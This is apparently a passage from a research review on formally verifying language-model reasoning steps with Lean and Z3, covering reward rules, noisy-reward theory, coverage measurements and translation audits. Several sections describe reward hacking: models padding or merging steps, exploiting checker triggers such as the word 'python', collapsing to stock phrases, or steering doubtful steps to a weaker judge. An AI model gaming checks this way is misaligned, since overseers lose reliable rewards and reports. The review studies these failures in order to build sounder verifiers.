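Leaving some reasoning unchecked is safer if the model cannot choose which parts. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. For every question, the model must argue for all three possibilities. Lean checks the proofs of "true" and "false", while the argument for "unknown" has no formal proof and receives no verification reward. VeriLogic compares each argument only with arguments of the same type in other answers, so the missing reward does not put "unknown" at a disadvantage. The model also cannot gain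 by writing only the unchecked argument, because it has to write all three.

If verification earns a bonus on top of other rewards, leaving out the bonus has the same effect as counting the verification as failed. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang et al., 2026) uses such a bonus in SPRING, a system that trains models on logic puzzles with the SMT solver Z3. The model translates each puzzle's clues itself. If the translated clues contradict each other, any step would pass, so SPRING drops the reward for the steps and keeps the rewards for accuracy and format, which total at most 0.85. With a consistent translation, the model can earn up to 0.70 more.

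A model judge can assess steps that Lean cannot express, but it brings back the weaknesses of neural reward models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one study, a language model judge tended to approve answers that opened with stock phrases, and after training, 94% of the outputs had become "Thought Process:". In a system that uses both Lean and a judge, the model being trained could learn to write its doubtful steps in a form that Lean cannot handle, so that they go to the judge.

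Learning the weight from outcomes means fitting it so that the total score predicts which solutions have right answers. Safe learns to combine its verdicts this way when it chooses among solutions. The method has two drawbacks for a training reward. Some solutions reach the right answer by luck, so the fitted weight partly reflects how often vague reasoning happens to succeed. The weight is also fitted to solutions the model wrote before training, so it becomes out of date as the model changes its style in response to the reward.

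### Padding and merging

A reward rule also affects how a model divides its reasoning into steps, even if Lean can check every step. Rewarding the share of steps that pass encourages padding. A solution with eight passing steps out of ten scores 0.8. If the model adds ten trivial identities, 18 of the 20 steps pass and the score rises to 0.9.

The all-steps rule gives no credit for padding, but it encourages the model to merge steps. If each step passes with probability 0.87 and the chances are independent, ten steps all pass with probability 0.25 and five steps with probability 0.50. Merging raises the chance of reward until the larger steps become too hard for the prover. A better prover therefore passes more steps with gaps in their reasoning, unless the pipeline also limits how much a single step may do. PRoSFI allows each step fewer than five dependencies, which is meant to keep steps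 small.

SPRING tackles padding by rewarding only novel steps. A step is novel if it follows from the puzzle, does not restate a clue, and does not follow from the earlier accepted steps and the puzzle's general rules alone. Ali and colleagues tested this on logic-grid puzzles with a model of about 4 billion parameters. With the novelty reward, the model solved 73.7% of the puzzles, compared with 61.4% without it, and its correct solutions averaged 22.4 steps instead of 35.2.

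The comparison supports rewarding novelty, but it does not show that rewarding valid steps causes padding. Solutions also grew longer in the version without the novelty reward, which did not reward steps just for being valid. That version rewarded consistency with the final answer and penalized contradictions.

The definition of novelty also suits puzzles better than algebra. In a puzzle, a new deduction usually uses a clue not yet used. In the earlier example, the factored equation and the conclusion that n = 7 or n = −8 are both equivalent to n² + n = 56, so SPRING's test would classify them as restatements of a premise. Only the last step, which uses the fact that n is positive, would count as novel.

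PROOF-R1 traces back from the answer, which handles this case better because the trace includes all of these steps. But this method relies on the dependencies the model declares. A model could cite a useless step in another step to get it included, and the system would have to detect that the citing step did not need it.

### How errors multiply

Under the all-steps rule, small error rates have a large effect. If a correct step passes with probability p, independently of the others, a correct solution with n steps passes whole with probability pⁿ. Two values of p in the range of published measurements are 0.87 and 0.76:

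| | p = 0.87 | p = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten correct steps pass | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Average score under the first-failure rule | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average score under the share rule | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Suppose a PRoSFI-style program samples eight correct ten-step solutions to a problem, and each step independently passes its check with probability p. The chance that at least one solution passes all ten checks is about 90% at p = 0.87 and about 41% at p = 0.76. In the remaining 59% of groups at p = 0.76, all eight solutions earn 0.3, so the model learns nothing from them. When two of the eight pass, they get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58, although all eight are equally good.

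The share rule is more lenient, but a single fatal mistake barely lowers the score. Suppose a wrong step passes 10% of the time. At p = 0.87, replacing one of ten correct steps with a wrong one lowers the average score by only 0.077, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.106 that chance alone produces in the score of a fully correct solution.

Real verdicts are unlikely to be independent, because the steps of one solution share a topic and a notation. Suppose half of all solutions use methods whose steps pass with probability 0.98, and the other half use methods whose steps pass with probability 0.76. The average is still 0.87, but a ten-step solution now has a 44% chance of passing every step, instead of 25%. The chance is 82% for the first group and 6% for the second. When both kinds of method can solve the same problem, training will strongly favor the one that is easier to check.

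### What the theory of noisy rewards says

Researchers have studied wrong verdicts mostly for rewards that judge a whole answer. A false positive is a reward for an answer that does not deserve it, and a false negative is the refusal of a reward to one that does. Gupta and Joshi describe a simple model in which the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer deserves the reward. The average reward is then

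(false-positive rate) + J × (deserved reward), where J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the first term, so errors shrink the useful signal by the factor J. It then divides by the standard deviation, which changes the scale again. In this model, learning slows as J falls, stops when J is zero and goes in the wrong direction when J is negative.

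The formula shows how solution length affects the all-steps rule. Suppose again that correct steps pass with probability 0.87 and wrong steps with probability 0.1, and compare correct solutions with solutions that contain one wrong step. J falls from 0.77 for one-step solutions to 0.22 for ten-step solutions. At both lengths a correct solution is 8.7 times as likely to pass as a flawed one, so the reward still favors sound reasoning, but ten-step solutions earn it much less often.

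Models can learn from rather noisy rewards. In one experiment covered by Gupta and Joshi, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed 30%, which the simple formula does not predict.

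False positives seem to do more harm than false negatives. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and artificial errors in the reward. The model's average accuracy on six benchmarks was 48.4% with a clean reward, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives. These results favor strict checking, although the difference is small and the errors were random.

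The errors of a Lean pipeline are largely systematic, which makes them more dangerous than random errors, because a model can learn to trigger an error that depends on how it writes. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker for arithmetic tasks wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean reward. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. In a Lean pipeline, a phrasing that reliably produces contradictory hypotheses or an empty translation could act as a trigger.

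Models also adapt to systematic false negatives. One checker in the review rejected answers in English, and the model began to answer in Chinese. A model that learned to avoid geometric arguments because Lean cannot check them would be adapting in the same way.

One theorem deals directly with step labels from formal tools. Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, consider a process reward model that learns from such labels and is then tested on other tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ, they bound its expected test error by

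training error + Δ + D + 2DL + √((KL + ln(4√m/δ)) / 2m) + 2ℜ

Here m is the number of labeled steps and Δ is the probability that the formal tool labels a step wrongly. (The paper calls Δ the "formal verification accuracy", although a higher value means lower accuracy.) D measures how much the training steps differ from the test steps, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. L limits how sharply the model's score can change between similar steps. KL measures how far training has moved the model from a starting distribution chosen in advance, and ℜ measures how flexible this type of model is. The last two terms of the bound normally shrink as m grows, but Δ and D do not, so more data cannot make up for wrong labels or for training steps that differ from the test steps.

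The theorem relies on strong assumptions. It treats the labeled steps as independent samples, but steps from the same solution depend on each other. It also assumes that the formal tool gives similar labels to similar steps, but changing one sign can make a correct step wrong. If the training steps are logic exercises and the test steps are ordinary mathematics, D could be close to 1. The bound on the error rate would then exceed 1 and rule nothing out.

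Rahman and Alsharari report that the bound is on average 1.9 times the observed error, but their figures are hard to reconcile. For one setting, they give an observed error of 0.082 and an accuracy of 78.6%, though that accuracy would normally mean an error of 0.214.

The theorem does not apply when verdicts are used directly as a reinforcement learning reward. It assumes a fixed distribution of steps, but reinforcement learning changes that distribution in response to the reward. Gupta and Joshi consider this the largest gap in the field, because no theory yet describes how GRPO behaves when a model can learn to exploit the checker's errors.

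## Measurements of how much of a solution can be checked

How the reward treats unchecked steps matters little if there are few of them. Published figures for the share of steps checked range from about half to more than nine in ten. Much of this variation arises because some researchers calculate the share from every step of a solution, while others include only the steps that reached the prover.

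### Counting every step

The largest count comes from Safe. Liu and colleagues had Llama 3.1, a small open model, solve 500 problems from the training part of MATH, and split its solutions into 43,652 steps. GPT-4o wrote Lean statements that compile for 30,809 of the steps, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proved 25,017 of these. Coverage was therefore 57% of all steps, or 81% of the formalized ones. (Liu and colleagues print the formalized share as 72.2%, but their counts give 70.6%.)

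The other 12,843 steps never became valid Lean statements, either because they had nothing to check or because GPT-4o failed to translate their claims. The share of claims in these solutions that Lean proved is therefore between 57%, if all of these steps made claims, and 81%, if none did.

Even a perfect checker would not prove 100% of the steps, because some of them are wrong. Llama 3.1 answered 49% of the MATH-500 problems correctly with one attempt at each. The count of proved steps also includes some whose Lean statement doesn't match the meaning of the original step.

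GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, sorted the Lean statements by field:

| Field | Statements | Share proved |
|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 11,515 | 82.1% |
| Algebra | 5,525 | 81.7% |
| Combinatorics | 9,414 | 81.4% |
| Other | 3,482 | 79.1% |
| Geometry | 873 | 72.3% |

Geometry has the lowest proof rate. More strikingly, it accounts for less than 3% of the statements, even though it is one of the seven subjects in MATH. GPT-4o probably failed to translate many geometric steps and turned others into algebra. GPT-4o-mini saw only the Lean statement, so it would probably have put a geometric step written as an equation under algebra.

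The high rate for combinatorics is also hard to interpret, because some of these statements may cover only the arithmetic of a counting step, as in the earlier outfits example.

More attempts by DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 would probably not have helped much, since it still proved more than 80% with 8 attempts per statement instead of 16.

### Counting the steps a model submits

Ospanov and colleagues report that HERMES proved 87% of formalized steps on MATH and 76% on AIME. The model solving the problems was DeepSeek-V3.2, which is much stronger than Llama 3.1.

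These figures correspond to Safe's 81%, not its 57%, because they exclude two groups of steps. The solving model selects which steps to submit, and it called the checker only 5.5 times per problem on MATH and 10.4 times on AIME. The figures also exclude submitted steps for which HERMES can't find an acceptable translation. If a solution has 20 steps, the model submits 6 of them, and Lean proves 5, coverage is 83% by HERMES's method of counting and 25% by the method that gave 57% for Safe.

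The remaining gap between 87% and 81% also depends on more than the two checkers. HERMES had a newer prover and a solver that made fewer mistakes, both of which raise its figure. But it was instructed to check the critical steps, which may be harder to prove than average.

Ospanov and colleagues also sorted samples of steps by topic, taking 50 proved and 50 unproved steps from each benchmark. Geometry was the most common topic among the unproved steps, with 16 on MATH and 14 on AIME, but it accounted for only 1 of the proved steps on MATH and 6 on AIME. Combining these samples with the overall coverage gives a rough proof rate for geometry of about 30% on MATH and just under 60% on AIME, compared with about 95% and 90% for equations and polynomials. The samples are small, and the 30% depends on a single proved step, but the gap is much wider than in Safe's results.

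Ospanov and colleagues attribute the difference to Mathlib, which has more than 56,000 declarations in algebra but only about 5,800 in geometry. This can't be the whole explanation, because number theory has only about 6,500, yet it had the highest proof rate in Safe and accounted for none of the 50 unproved steps from MATH. Tactics such as `omega` and `norm_num` can settle many statements about whole numbers without a specialized theorem, while these pipelines have no equally convenient tool for school geometry.

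### What stays unchecked

Steps go unchecked for quite different reasons:

| Kind of step | Example | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | "Let us factor the equation." | There is nothing to prove |
| Plan or backtracking | "That fails, so let me try k = 2." | There may be nothing to prove, but earlier claims may no longer count |
| Diagram | "In the figure, D lies between B and C." | The translator may not see the figure |
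| Without loss of generality | "Without loss of generality, a ≤ b." | The translator has to state a symmetry |
| Counting argument | "The n people exchange n(n − 1)/2 handshakes." | The translator has to define what the step counts |
| Concept missing from Mathlib | "By Schur–Weyl duality, the space splits as follows." | The library lacks a definition or theorem |
| Proof out of reach | "Note that 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime." | The prover runs out of time or attempts |

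Only the first two kinds are outside Lean's scope in principle. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) divides the steps that make no new claim into five types: introducing a variable, stating the goal, announcing a strategy, repeating a known fact, and declaring the proof complete. The paper's tool, which checks students' proofs in linear algebra, doesn't verify repeated facts. It once accepted a wrong step because it had misclassified a new claim as a repeated one.

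Backtracking is harder to handle because it changes the status of other steps. In an example from Ospanov and colleagues, a model writes an identity for the inverse cotangent and adds, "But, I'm not sure if this is accurate. Let me verify." The remark contains nothing to check. If the identity is false, refuting it should count against the solution only if the model goes on to use it. A checker that reads one step at a time can't determine whether the model does so.

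When a problem includes a diagram, the difficulty is getting the diagram's information into the Lean statement. Lean can express that D lies between B and C, and a translator can add this as a hypothesis, but the Lean check doesn't confirm that the figure shows it.

"Without loss of generality" is easy to mistranslate. If the translator makes a ≤ b the goal, the statement is false, since a could be larger. If it makes a ≤ b a hypothesis of the later steps, these can all pass without any check that the other case follows by symmetry. Lean can express the missing argument:

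```lean
theorem by_symmetry (P : ℝ → ℝ → Prop)
    (sym : ∀ a b, P a b → P b a)
    (ordered : ∀ a b, a ≤ b → P a b) :
    ∀ a b, P a b := by
  intro a b
  rcases le_total a b with h | h
  · exact ordered a b h
  · exact sym b a (ordered b a h)
```

Here P stands for any statement about two real numbers a and b. If P stays true when a and b are swapped, and holds whenever a ≤ b, then it always holds. To use this theorem, the translator has to identify P in the solution and write the symmetry as a separate claim.

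Counting arguments take similar effort. For the handshake formula, the translator can define a handshake as a set of two people. Mathlib has a theorem that counts such sets, so the proof is short once the translator has written the statement.

Missing concepts are becoming less of a problem. More than 750 contributors have formalized over 270,000 theorems, according to a presentation by Lean (2026). Lean's website also describes Tau Ceti, a project in which AI systems write and review further mathematics on top of Mathlib under human direction. Its recent results include Schur–Weyl duality, a theorem in representation theory. Missing concepts matter more for advanced mathematics than for the school and competition problems used in most of these experiments.

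The last kind depends entirely on the prover. Showing that 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime by trial division would take hundreds of millions of steps. Mathlib contains a much faster test for numbers of this form, but it helps only if the prover uses it.

### Polished solutions and exploratory reasoning

These figures come from fairly tidy solutions. Llama 3.1 wrote ordinary chains of thought, and DeepSeek-V3.2 ran in its "non-thinking" mode, with a limit of 8,192 tokens for the prompt and response combined. Models trained like DeepSeek-R1 often write much longer traces, in which they try an approach, reconsider it, start again and check their results.

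A small example from Safe's splitting instructions shows why it is hard to decide which steps to count toward coverage. The solution looks for the smallest positive integer that meets two conditions, and it has 24 steps. Three of them only state an aim or a plan. Fifteen try the values k = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, and only the last value works. The conclusion that 14 is the smallest solution depends on the 12 steps about the failed values. In a longer trace, by contrast, an abandoned attempt may contribute nothing. Coverage would then depend heavily on whether the checker counts abandoned steps and how it recognizes them.

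Nobody seems to have published a figure for how much of a long exploratory trace can be checked. The nearest evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who tested LeanSide in a university course, using 137 proofs that students were still working on, many of them wrong or unfinished. Experts judged 1,038 of the steps correct. LeanSide mistranslated 18 of these and wrongly rejected 40 of the other 1,020, so about 94% of the correct steps were translated faithfully and accepted.

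This is the highest step-level figure available, but the course used only 14 questions, and the researchers prepared a library of useful lemmas for them. For most questions, they tested the library on full-credit answers from earlier exams and added lemmas where the prover failed. The count also seems to include steps that only introduce something, such as an assumption, which LeanSide accepts automatically. LeanSide rejected some correct steps that followed an unusual strategy.

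Even at this rate, errors add up over a proof. Of the 56 proofs that experts considered fully correct, LeanSide accepted 41, reported an error in 11, and marked 4 as incomplete. These proofs averaged only about eight steps, far fewer than a long model trace has.

### Giving each step the right premises

Coverage also depends on which earlier results the translator receives with each step. Cabral, Do and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ProofFlow*, using 184 undergraduate theorems with written proofs. Their system first draws a graph of the conditions and earlier steps that each step uses. The translator receives only these premises in one version and everything that came before in the other.

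With the stronger set of models, 53.3% of steps were free of errors in the first version and 42.8% in the second. The second version's extra premises mainly hurt translation. The share of steps with faulty Lean statements rose from 38.9% to 47.0%, while the share with prover failures rose only from 5.6% to 7.6%. With the weaker models, tracking dependencies hardly changed the share of error-free steps, which was 33.7% in the first version and 32.8% in the second.

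The test for an error-free step is stricter than in Safe, because a language model also grades whether the Lean statement matches the original. In the first version, Lean accepted the finished code for 74% of steps, so many of those steps must have failed the language model's check. However, Cabral and colleagues count the theorem's conditions and the definitions as steps. These make up roughly a third of the total and need a translation but no proof, so the error-free rate for actual inferences was probably below 53%.

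Extra premises can also let the prover bypass the reasoning it should check. One proof in the collection shows that n² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8 if n is odd. It writes n as 2k + 1, squares this to get 4k² + 4k + 1, and factors that as 4k(k + 1) + 1. When the prover had all the earlier steps as premises, it derived the factored form directly from n = 2k + 1, without using the expanded form. The factored form is correct, but Lean had not checked the proof's inference from the expanded form to the factored one.

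The experiment doesn't show what happens when a pipeline checks each step without assuming the earlier ones. In their abstract, Cabral and colleagues describe one of their baselines, StepProof, as handling steps independently, but in the main text they explain that it assumes all the preceding steps. Lean accepted at most 13% of StepProof's steps, partly because StepProof builds a single Lean proof, where one error invalidates everything after it. If each step were checked in isolation, the prover would have only the problem's conditions as premises and would often have to redo the earlier reasoning.

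### Reasoning outside mathematics

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, applied the same idea to general reasoning. Their system translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "every child under 21 qualifies", and checks it with the solver Z3 instead of Lean. They report the share of whole chains of thought in which every step passed:

| Questions | Chains that passed | Without added premises |
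|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles with stated rules) | 45.2% | 3.3% |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 25.3% | 2.9% |
| LegalBench-SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 0.6% |

These figures are lower than the others partly because a single failure disqualifies the whole chain, as it does under the all-steps rule.

The last column shows a more basic difference from mathematics. Suppose a solution says that Charlie was born in 2005 and so is at most 18 in 2023. The conclusion doesn't follow formally without the rule that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. In VeriCoT, a language model looks for such premises in the source document or supplies them from common sense, and almost no chains passed without these premises.

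The solver can prove that the conclusion follows from the premises, but another language model has to judge whether the premises are acceptable. That model approved between 84% and 93% of the common-sense premises, depending on the dataset. In some fields, passing the check was only weak evidence that a chain's answer was right. On BioASQ, 84.3% of the chains that passed had the right answer, compared with 81.4% of all chains. A mathematical problem usually states most of its premises, so formally checking a solution depends less on a model's judgment of what is true.

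### Limits of Lean and limits of the translators

Most of the obstacles so far come from the models used with Lean rather than from Lean itself. Safe used GPT-4o, from 2024, and HERMES used a translator and a prover with 8 billion parameters each, both from 2025. With only one proof attempt per step, the prover caused up to 95% of HERMES's inconclusive checks, whereas the translator caused most of the errors in ProofFlow. One likely reason for this difference is that ProofFlow graded translations more strictly and used more advanced mathematics.

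How a pipeline splits a solution also affects how much of it can be checked. In *Efficient Test-Time Optimization for Multi-Agent Proof Autoformalization*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026, a different team from the one behind Safe) tested newer models on ProofFlow's 184 theorems. Their system, TOMAP, rewrites the list of steps several times before translating it, to make each step small and self-contained. For 40.2% of the theorems, Lean accepted the whole proof and a language model judged it faithful. In their tests, ProofFlow reached 15.8%, and the coding agent Codex reached 21.2% when it translated each proof in one go.

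TOMAP's result fell to 21.1% when a smaller model did the splitting, although the translator and the prover stayed the same. In another experiment, Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave an earlier pipeline Lean's error messages and let it revise only one part of its work. After five rounds, Lean accepted 51.1% of the proofs when the pipeline could revise the steps, 45.1% when it could revise the Lean statements, and 33.7% when it could revise the Lean proofs. Many steps that look uncheckable may therefore just need clearer wording.

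The same tests show that acceptance by Lean alone is a poor measure of coverage. Lean accepted code from one system, ProofBridge, for 92.9% of the theorems, but the judge rated only 9.2% of ProofBridge's translations as faithful to the original proofs.

No step-level count exists for the strongest models of late 2026, but there are whole-proof figures for the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. Many of these results solve open research problems, so Lean's language and library don't rule out advanced mathematics when the translator and the prover are strong enough.

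This is still different from checking 45% of the reasoning, because a Lean proof can take a different route from the paper's and may cover only part of the result. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Xena's finding that for around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code lacks even a statement of the paper's main theorem. For instance, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

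The absence of Lean code from a paper also doesn't show that formalization failed. Xena's impression, in the same quotation, is that OpenAI published before some formalizations were complete. A pipeline built from current models would therefore probably reach higher coverage than Safe and HERMES report, especially in geometry and other areas where their translators and provers were weak. But better models would not raise coverage to 100% of steps, because plans, repetitions and changes of mind contain nothing for Lean to prove.

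## Audits of the verdicts: sound steps rejected and flawed steps accepted

Coverage figures take Lean's verdicts at face value. But a step that passes can still be flawed, and a step that fails can be sound:

| | The check passes | The check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sound step | Right verdict | Wrong verdict, from a bad translation, faulty Lean code or a weak prover |
| Flawed step | Wrong verdict, usually from a translation that leaves out the flaw | Right verdict |

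To find the wrong verdicts, someone has to judge the steps or their translations separately. Researchers have used both people and language models as judges, with different degrees of blinding:

| Audit | Judge | Material | Blinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, whole proofs | Claude Opus 5 | 99 proofs | The judge did not see the labels |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, single steps | Claude Opus 5 | 180 failed steps | The judge knew that a checker had flagged each step |
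| Ospanov and colleagues | Human experts | 100 steps from each of two benchmarks | None described |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 30,809 Lean statements | None described |

The first two audits mainly show sound steps being rejected. The other two measure translation accuracy, which determines how easily a flawed step can be accepted.

### Sound steps rejected

In LeanPRM, a model writes each step in both ordinary language and Lean. To test the resulting labels, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a sample of 100 proofs, which they drew before filtering out doubtful failures. The judge had to name the first incorrect step, if there was one, and its prompt told it not to assume that a proof was correct or incorrect. It gave a usable answer for 99 proofs:

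| | Labeled correct | Labeled incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge found no error | 51 | 20 |
| Judge found an error | 1 | 27 |

The judge disputed 1 of the 52 proofs labeled correct, but it found no error in 20 of the 47 (43%) labeled incorrect. With so few proofs, the true share could plausibly be between 30% and 57%.

The number of disputed passes is low because both Lean and a second model checked each proof. The second model had to confirm that the proof's ordinary-language text matched its Lean code before the proof could count as correct.

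The 43% could be too low, because the judge and Lean counted as agreeing even if they found different errors, or too high, because the judge sometimes misses errors. In a separate test, one proof had to show that a sum of quadratics is zero at two different real numbers. It ended after introducing the letter S for a sum, without finding either number. Lean rejected the proof, but Claude Opus 5 and three other leading models accepted all 19 steps.

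The second audit covered the failed steps, which the pipeline had sorted by type of error. The judge assessed 30 steps of each of six types, deciding whether a strong grader would accept each one as true and adequately justified. The prompt included a note that a proof checker had flagged the step, which should have made the judge more inclined to find fault.

| Type of error | Judge found the step sound | Share of all failed proofs |
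|---|---|---|
| *Problems with the Lean code* | | |
| Rewriting in the wrong direction | 28 of 30 | 2.7% |
| Misapplying a theorem | 26 of 30 | 9.2% |
| Relying on a tactic that can't prove the goal | 23 of 30 | 13.4% |
| Other | 26 of 30 | 9.5% |
| *Problems with the mathematics* | | |
| Unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 | 21.3% |
| Invalid bound in an inequality | 13 of 30 | 11.3% |

For the four types attributed to the Lean code, the judge found 77% to 93% of the steps sound. In one example, a proof had to show that 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1 whenever d divides n. It correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the Lean code referred to this fact in a form that Mathlib did not accept. The step failed, and the pipeline labeled it and the next two steps incorrect.

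Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed these four types from their data but kept the mathematical types, although the judge found 43% of the steps sound in each of the two largest. They explain that most of these steps were correct, but their Lean code had failed for formal reasons and the pipeline had misclassified them. The two types make up about half of the failures they kept. So even if every other type contained only real errors, roughly a fifth of the remaining proofs labeled incorrect would have a sound step marked as the first error.

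Guo and colleagues found that LeanSide wrongly rejected only about 4% of the correct steps that it had translated faithfully. This is much lower than the error rates in the LeanPRM audits, but those audits measured the share of rejected steps that were sound. The two measures can differ widely. If 950 of 1,000 steps are sound, and a checker rejects 4% of those (38 steps) and all 50 flawed ones, then 43% of its rejections are wrong.

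### Flawed steps accepted

A flawed step can pass if its translation is wrong in the right way. Suppose a solution says of an integer n, "n² > 9, so n > 3." This is a mistake, because n could be −4. A faithful translation has no proof, but three unfaithful ones do:

```lean
-- Faithful, and false for n = -4
theorem faithful (n : ℤ) (h : n ^ 2 > 9) : n > 3 := by
  sorry

theorem wrong_type (n : ℕ) (h : n ^ 2 > 9) : n > 3 := by
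  nlinarith

theorem weakened (n : ℤ) (h : n ^ 2 > 9) :
    n > 3 ∨ n < -3 := by
  by_cases h1 : n > 3
  · left; exact h1
  · right; nlinarith

theorem repaired (n : ℤ) (hn : 0 ≤ n) (h : n ^ 2 > 9) :
    n > 3 := by
  nlinarith
```

`wrong_type` makes n a natural number, which rules out −4. `weakened` replaces the conclusion with one that does follow. `repaired` adds the condition missing from the solution.

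Repairs are a particular risk because language models tend to write sensible mathematics even when the original is not sensible. Guo and colleagues warn that silently repairing a flawed argument would keep students from seeing whether their own reasoning had passed. Under the strict standard in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), a translation fails if it relies on a linking fact that the original text never states, even if the fact is true. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) describes a simple test for unfaithful translations, which is to change one number in the problem, translate it again, and see whether the new number appears in the Lean code.

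A translator can also put the claim itself among the hypotheses, which makes the proof trivial. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes a Lean library for research in economics and computation, gives this as an example of a subtle translation mistake. Errors and imprecision in translating statements were the most common problem in that project.

A strong prover can also bypass a flaw by proving the conclusion in its own way, as in the ProofFlow example, where it skipped an intermediate step.

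A few passes involve no real proof at all. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found one training proof labeled correct whose Lean code contained `sorry`.

### How accurate the translations are

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested eight translation systems on 227 university-level statements to measure how often translations compile but have the wrong meaning. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models from different families both judged it faithful. In a random sample, this test matched the majority human verdict in 91.5% of cases and rarely accepted an unfaithful translation.

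The share of statements that compiled was 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points higher than the share accepted. The gap was largest for an agent that could use tools, which produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements but passed the full test for only 57.7%. Feedback from Lean accounted for most of the agent's improvement in compiling, but nearly half of that improvement came from translations that failed the test of meaning. Retrying until the code compiles can therefore add unfaithful translations along with faithful ones. These were whole theorem statements, which may be harder to translate than single steps.

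The largest audit of single steps is Liu and colleagues' test of Safe's translations, which were written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini rated 80.9% of the 30,809 statements as good matches for the original step, 0.4% as fair and 18.6% as poor. Because GPT-4o-mini is a smaller relative of GPT-4o, it may make some of the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues say the ratings agree with what they saw when they read translations themselves, but they give no figures for their own reading.

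The proportion of statements with good translations is almost the same as the proportion proved, 81.2%, but they may not be the same statements. The paper doesn't report how many of the proved statements had good translations. Based on the totals alone, between 79 and 5,871 of the 25,017 proved statements (0.3% to 23%) had only a fair or poor translation, so mistranslation could be a minor or a serious source of passes.

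The human audit of HERMES has a similar gap. Ospanov and colleagues had experts compare formalized steps with their originals, and the experts found 86% of the translations accurate on MATH and 80% on AIME. Each sample contained 50 proved steps and 50 for which the prover had found neither a proof nor a disproof, but the accuracy figures are not broken down by group. Depending on how many of the 14 inaccurate translations on MATH were among the proved steps, between 0% and 28% of those passes are unreliable. On AIME, the upper limit is 40%.

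The overall figures also depend on the share of unproved steps, which make up half of each sample but only 13% of formalized steps on MATH and 24% on AIME. If inaccurate translations are more often unprovable, as seems likely, HERMES's usual translation accuracy is higher than the audit's figures. But the inaccurate translations in the audit had already passed HERMES's back-translation test, so that test misses some errors.

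Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, try to limit the damage by counting Lean's result only if the translation seems faithful. A language model gives three scores between 0 and 1, which FaithSieve combines as

faithfulness = √(premises × conclusion) × overall meaning

The first two scores measure how much of the step's premises and conclusion the Lean statement preserves. The third covers broader mistakes, such as reversing an implication. If a translation keeps only half the premises but scores 1 on everything else, its faithfulness is about 0.71. When faithfulness is too low, the system revises the translation and tests it again.

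Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on two sets of proofs with expert-verified labels. It had to identify the first error in each proof or report that there was none. It was right on 81.4% of 350 Olympiad problems and 84.5% of 200 university problems, compared with 72.3% and 75.0% for GPT-5.4 judging the proofs directly. FaithSieve itself uses GPT-5.4 to split proofs into smaller inferences and checks some claims without Lean, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from Lean.

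### What one verdict says about the answer

Liu and colleagues also compared Safe's verdicts with the final answers. Of the steps that Lean proved, 56.7% came from solutions with the right answer. Of the formalized steps that it failed to prove, 40.4% did. The odds that a step came from a solution with the right answer were therefore about 1.9 times as high if the step had passed:

(0.567 / 0.433) / (0.404 / 0.596) ≈ 1.9

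The verdict on a single step is weak evidence of whether the solution's answer is right. About 54% of all formalized steps came from solutions with right answers. A pass raises the estimated chance of a right answer by only 3 percentage points from that baseline, while a failure lowers it by 13 points. Failures have a larger effect because they are less common. About 14% of the formalized steps failed in solutions with right answers, and 24% failed in solutions with wrong ones.

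Much of this weakness comes from using the final answer as the standard. A solution with one error can still contain many sound steps, all of which should pass, so the odds ratio doesn't measure how often a verdict on a step is correct. It does show that one verdict would give a training program little information about the answer. The verdicts in a solution also tend to depend on each other, so a program can't simply multiply the odds for each step.

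### Disproved steps behind right answers

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report much higher failure rates in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*. Formal checks disproved 39.3% of the steps in chains of thought with right answers and 52.4% in those with wrong answers. They conclude that models widely rely on superficial patterns, rather than sound reasoning, to reach right answers.

Cao and colleagues don't report which model wrote these chains, how many steps they checked, how they translated them, or whether anyone reviewed the translations. The system they go on to build uses Python programs instead of Lean. A language model writes a program for a step, often using the solver Z3 or the algebra package SymPy, and the program prints a verdict based on the result. If the 39.3% came from similar programs, it depends heavily on whether each program tested the right thing.

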